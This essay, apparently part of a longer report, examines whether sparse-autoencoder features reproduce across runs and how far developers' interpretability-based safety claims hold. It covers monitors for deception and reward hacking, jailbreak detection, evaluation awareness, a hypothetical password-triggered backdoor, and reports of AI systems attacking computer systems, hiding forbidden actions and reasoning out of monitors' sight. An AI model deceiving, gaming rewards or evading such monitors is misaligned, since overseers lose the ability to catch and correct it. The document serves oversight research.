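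Wang and colleagues' two models were trained on the same text, while Ognev and colleagues' four models came from organizations that assemble their own. Shared text may account for much of the higher figure. Wang and colleagues' models also shared a tokenizer, and a latent could be matched with one in any layer, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model.

A cleaner experiment would extend Wang and colleagues' series by comparing two models with the same architecture trained on text that doesn't overlap, perhaps in different languages. Researchers could then measure how far the correlation falls below the 0.76 for models that differ only in their seed.

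## What feature agreement means for safety claims

AI developers already use features as evidence about their own models, mostly in system cards, the documents in which they report how they tested a new model. Disagreement between dictionaries weakens some of these claims much more than others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it means if another dictionary disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| This latent predicts bad behavior | Accuracy on new examples | Little, as long as the developer keeps the same SAE |
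| This latent causes the behavior | Interventions on the model | The cause may be something the latent only partly captures |
| The model has no feature for deception | A complete list of features | At least one of the lists is incomplete |

### Predicting bad behavior

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a page of an online summary of the card, an automated pipeline found latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), then periodically checked samples of training transcripts. The SAE came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary. To find latents that affect the output, the researchers used gradient attribution,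 which estimates how much a slight change in a latent's strength would change the output.

A monitor like this doesn't need unique features. The deception latent in the original SAE may be a good detector even if a second SAE has no such latent. Its quality depends on how many deceptive transcripts it misses and how many honest ones it flags, which gradient attribution doesn't measure. Both counts should come from transcripts that weren't used to choose the latent.

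False alarms are a particular problem when bad behavior is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 8% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive. These numbers would be the same whether or not the latent reappeared with a new seed.

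The seed matters if the developer retrains the SAE. In Li's experiments, at least 30% of matched latents had clearly different effects on the output, so a developer can't assume that the new deception latent works as well as the old one. The developer also needs to test accuracy again for a new version of the model, because the old SAE may not fit the new version's activations.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

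In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE latents could be used to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts. If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, such a classifier should rely on the important concepts rather than on accidental patterns in its training data.

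Classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as instructions to list synonyms for words in a harmful request.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, an ordinary linear probe, which reads the whole activation, scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. A single latent could not fit the training data well. About 20 latents together could, and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

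Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chats. On familiar test prompts, it fell by about 0.002. So even a probe that could use all the latents at once lacked some information that helped with unfamiliar prompts.

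Whatever its cause, this result counts against using current SAEs for this kind of monitoring, but it does not show whether the latents are features of the model. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the linear probe may combine many concepts that even a perfect SAE would keep separate. Alternatively, the model might have the concept and the SAE might have failed to learn it.

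Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the SAE probes won only rarely, mainly when many training labels were wrong or there was little data. Apollo Research found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior. Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat probes that use attention to combine information from different tokens.

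Smith and colleagues' team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this evidence and negative results on other tasks, but kept SAEs as one of its tools. Goodfire's later *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also uses probes for monitoring. It reports a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. The main remaining reason to search a dictionary for features to use as monitors is that a probe like this needs labeled examples of the behavior, which developers may not have for a problem they haven't thought of.

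### Showing that a latent causes behavior

A developer who wants to explain why a model behaved as it did needs more than accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an investigation of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes how latents related to evaluations became active more often as post-training went on. Researchers then steered the model away from these latents and from directions they had found by contrasting prompts about real and fictional scenarios. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

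The intervention makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation. The contrasting prompts also help, because they give directions that don't depend on the SAE. But steering can also change behavior by damaging the model generally. To rule that out, researchers need to steer with random directions of the same length and check that the misalignment rate doesn't rise as much. The size of the effect also matters. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when the researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness.

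Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, contains a more specific causal claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They traced the drop to a refusal feature that combined with harm-detection features to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this recovery, since damage would not be expected to correct so many answers.

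Even a clean intervention can mislead researchers about what a component does. Hu and colleagues point out that temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately stops it from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The temporary silencing also disrupts other regions that depend on the silenced one. Language models can compensate for damage too. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Removing a latent and seeing no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

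A second dictionary can help to show which part of a latent causes an effect. Suppose f is the direction of a feature for evaluation awareness, and two SAEs each mix it with something unrelated:

d = 0.9f + 0.44g and d′ = 0.9f + 0.44h

If f, g and h are perpendicular, the cosine between d and d′ is 0.81, so the latents count as a match. Steering with d alone can't show whether f or g changes the model's behavior. If steering with d′ has the same effect, f is the more likely cause, since otherwise g and h would both have to produce it. If steering with d′ has no effect, the cause is probably g, which would make the latent's label misleading.

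Developers also make claims about what a model represents, without saying that the representation causes anything. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions, it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". An active latent for transgression is good evidence that this information is in the activation. But to show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model acts differently.

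### Ruling a feature out

No developer seems to have claimed in a system card that its model has no feature for deception. Such a claim would need a complete list of the model's features, and Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to producing one. They are also unsure whether a definite set of "true concepts" exists.

Developers can unintentionally treat a monitor's results as evidence that a behavior never occurred. Suppose a developer reports that its model's deception latents were never active during training and concludes that the model never deceived anyone. That conclusion is sound only if those latents cover every way the model can deceive.

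Training more SAEs might seem to solve the problem. If a feature appears in any given dictionary with probability p, and the dictionaries are independent, the probability that n dictionaries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each dictionary has a 30% chance of finding the feature (p = 0.3), a single dictionary misses it 70% of the time. With five dictionaries, all five miss it 17% of the time, and with ten, all ten miss it 3% of the time. Nine dictionaries are enough to bring the risk of missing the feature below 5%.

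This is optimistic because it assumes that every feature has the same chance of appearing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT-2, about half of the latents reappeared nearly every time and about a tenth hardly ever did. Suppose instead that 28% of features appear with probability 0.95 and the other 72% with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the risk of missing a random feature falls much more slowly:

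| Dictionaries | Every feature has p = 0.3 | 28% have p = 0.95, 72% have p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 56% |
| 10 | 3% | 43% |

It now takes 52 dictionaries to bring the risk below 5%. Any other mixture with the same average would also leave a higher risk than equal chances, because extra runs mostly rediscover the easy features.

Real reappearance rates for GPT-2 are higher on average than in this example. But they cover only latents that at least one run found, so they tell us nothing about features that every run misses. If a share b of features can't appear in any run, the risk becomes

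b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ

With b = 0.2 and p = 0.3, ten dictionaries still miss a randomly chosen feature 22% of the time, and adding more dictionaries can't lower that rate below 20%.

Blind spots like this are likely because the runs usually share their text, layer and objective. If a model deceives people only in response to a secret password, and the password never appears in the training text, no seed will produce a latent for it. Every run may miss rare features for the same reason. In the realistic artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Dorrell showed that with an L1 penalty, a feature that is active only when another one is may never get its own latent. Varying the text, layer and type of SAE should therefore help more than adding seeds.

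Researchers also have to recognize the latent when it appears. If a deception latent appears in a dictionary 30% of the time and its description reveals its meaning 80% of the time, the chance of finding it in one dictionary is 24%. Even assuming independence, which is optimistic, the chance of missing it in all ten dictionaries rises from 3% to 6%.

A better way to estimate the risk is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. In the paper's method, which uses no dictionary of features, one language model describes an activation in ordinary text, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction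 accurate. Agents with access to these descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

If auditors found 19 of 20 planted problems, a clean result on a new model would be evidence that it has no problem. It wouldn't prove it, because behavior that arises on its own in training may be harder to find than behavior someone planted. But this detection rate would come from actual searches, whereas the rate in the calculation above had to be assumed.

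### Evidence for a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. A provider might do this by describing the parts of the model that produce a certain behavior. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description.

The study concerns circuits, not SAE features. A circuit here is a set of connections between a model's attention heads and its blocks of neurons, so its parts don't depend on a learned dictionary. Mahale used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible connections, and a well-studied task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

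Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective used to find important connections
- the way to disable a connection
- the altered text used for comparison
- the measure of how well a circuit works
- the threshold for keeping connections
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which here selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed both the analysis plan and the program that turned each circuit into a statement for the regulator in advance. In the standard version, each statement specified which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements.

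The plan called for 18,480 analyses, but one of the seven objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum is over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that a distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behavior, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that a sparse circuit in the late layers produced it, came from 28.5%. Two analysts who both followed published methods could therefore give a regulator contradictory accounts of the same behavior.

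Mahale proposes that providers file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses supports it. The loosest standard in the plan required 80%. The simplest statement Mahale tested had only two possible versions, and the more common one fell short of that standard, with support from 73% of analyses.

When all analyses used the same measure of how well a circuit works, the flip rate was still 59.4%. Using the same seed lowered it by only about 0.1 percentage points. If something similar holds for SAEs, a latent could reappear with every new seed and still depend heavily on other choices. This comparison is only suggestive, because seeds do different things in the two settings.

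The overall flip rate probably exaggerates the problem. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right. A regulator could reasonably reject an explanation that works so poorly. Many of the flips also come from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, using statements that named only the layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Part of that fall is trivial, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections touched so much of the model that they all led to the same statement.

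With size held fixed, the standard statements flipped 27.5% of the time for discovered circuits and 42.3% of the time for random circuits, which served as a control. The analyses therefore found something real about the model, but not enough to make the statements consistent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

After correcting for chance, Mahale found almost no agreement between the circuits about which examples they got right (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against the possibility that the circuits were different but equivalent, like two correct proofs of one theorem, because equivalent circuits should get the same examples right. The smallest circuits may have disagreed because they were close to guessing, but agreement was also low among larger and more accurate ones.

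One small model and one task are a narrow basis for conclusions about the systems regulators will examine, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M. But there is little reason to expect SAE features to do better without further checks, because an analyst who builds circuits from latents makes most of the same choices and must also choose a dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in neuroscience, where research groups that asked the same question of the same brain scans got different results.

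### Useful without being unique

Some of the most convincing uses of SAEs don't depend on whether their latents are properties of the model. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. All of the harmful prompts in their data were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. A classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks, so the researchers corrected the data.

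It doesn't matter here whether another SAE would have had a question-mark latent, because once the latent drew attention to the problem, anyone could confirm it by reading the prompts. The linear probe in their experiment also benefited, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. But SAEs may not have been necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe responds to most strongly.

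Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. They then checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. A description that these checks didn't support would have wasted some time, but it would not have led to a false conclusion.

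Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding of a model. One of its examples is studying why a model took a harmful action. Doing so requires good evidence about one action, which is much easier to get than a full list of features.

The December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team describes similar needs. Lindsey reports that Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what led to its decision. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to that thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6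 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These priorities call for monitors and causal explanations, neither of which requires a unique list of features. Results still need to be reproducible, since an explanation of a real incident may influence how the developer retrains the model. If another dictionary would have pointed to a different cause, the developer could fix the wrong thing. These priorities also don't fulfill the early hope of ruling out deception by searching a complete list of features, because investigations start from an incident that someone has already noticed.

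### What a feature-based claim should report

A developer who uses a latent only as a monitor can report its accuracy on new examples, including unfamiliar ones, and compare it with a linear probe. Anyone who goes further and says that the latent stands for something in the model should report at least the following:

- Results from several seeds, with different starting weights and a different order of the data. The report should give the matching rule and the number of runs with a match, not just an average for the dictionary. Five matches in five new runs are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true reappearance rate as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). It would take 59 matches in 59 runs to show that the rate is at least 95%.
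- Results from a second width or method. A different type of SAE is a stronger check than a slightly wider one, and a direction from contrasting prompts or a matching neuron is stronger still. If several analyses are defensible, the report should say what share of them supports the conclusion, as Mahale recommends.
- Random controls. These should include an SAE trained on a version of the model with random weights and an SAE with frozen random directions. Neither should support the claim as well as the original SAE does.
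- Results for subspaces, especially if the single latent has no match. Researchers can compare the small group of latents that represents the concept in each run, using random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. If the subspace returns but the latent does not, the claim should be about the subspace.
- Intervention tests. Researchers should remove and strengthen the latent, do the same with its counterpart from another dictionary, and compare both with random directions of equal length. They should say beforehand which behavior ought to change and which ought to stay the same, because a latent that changes everything explains very little.
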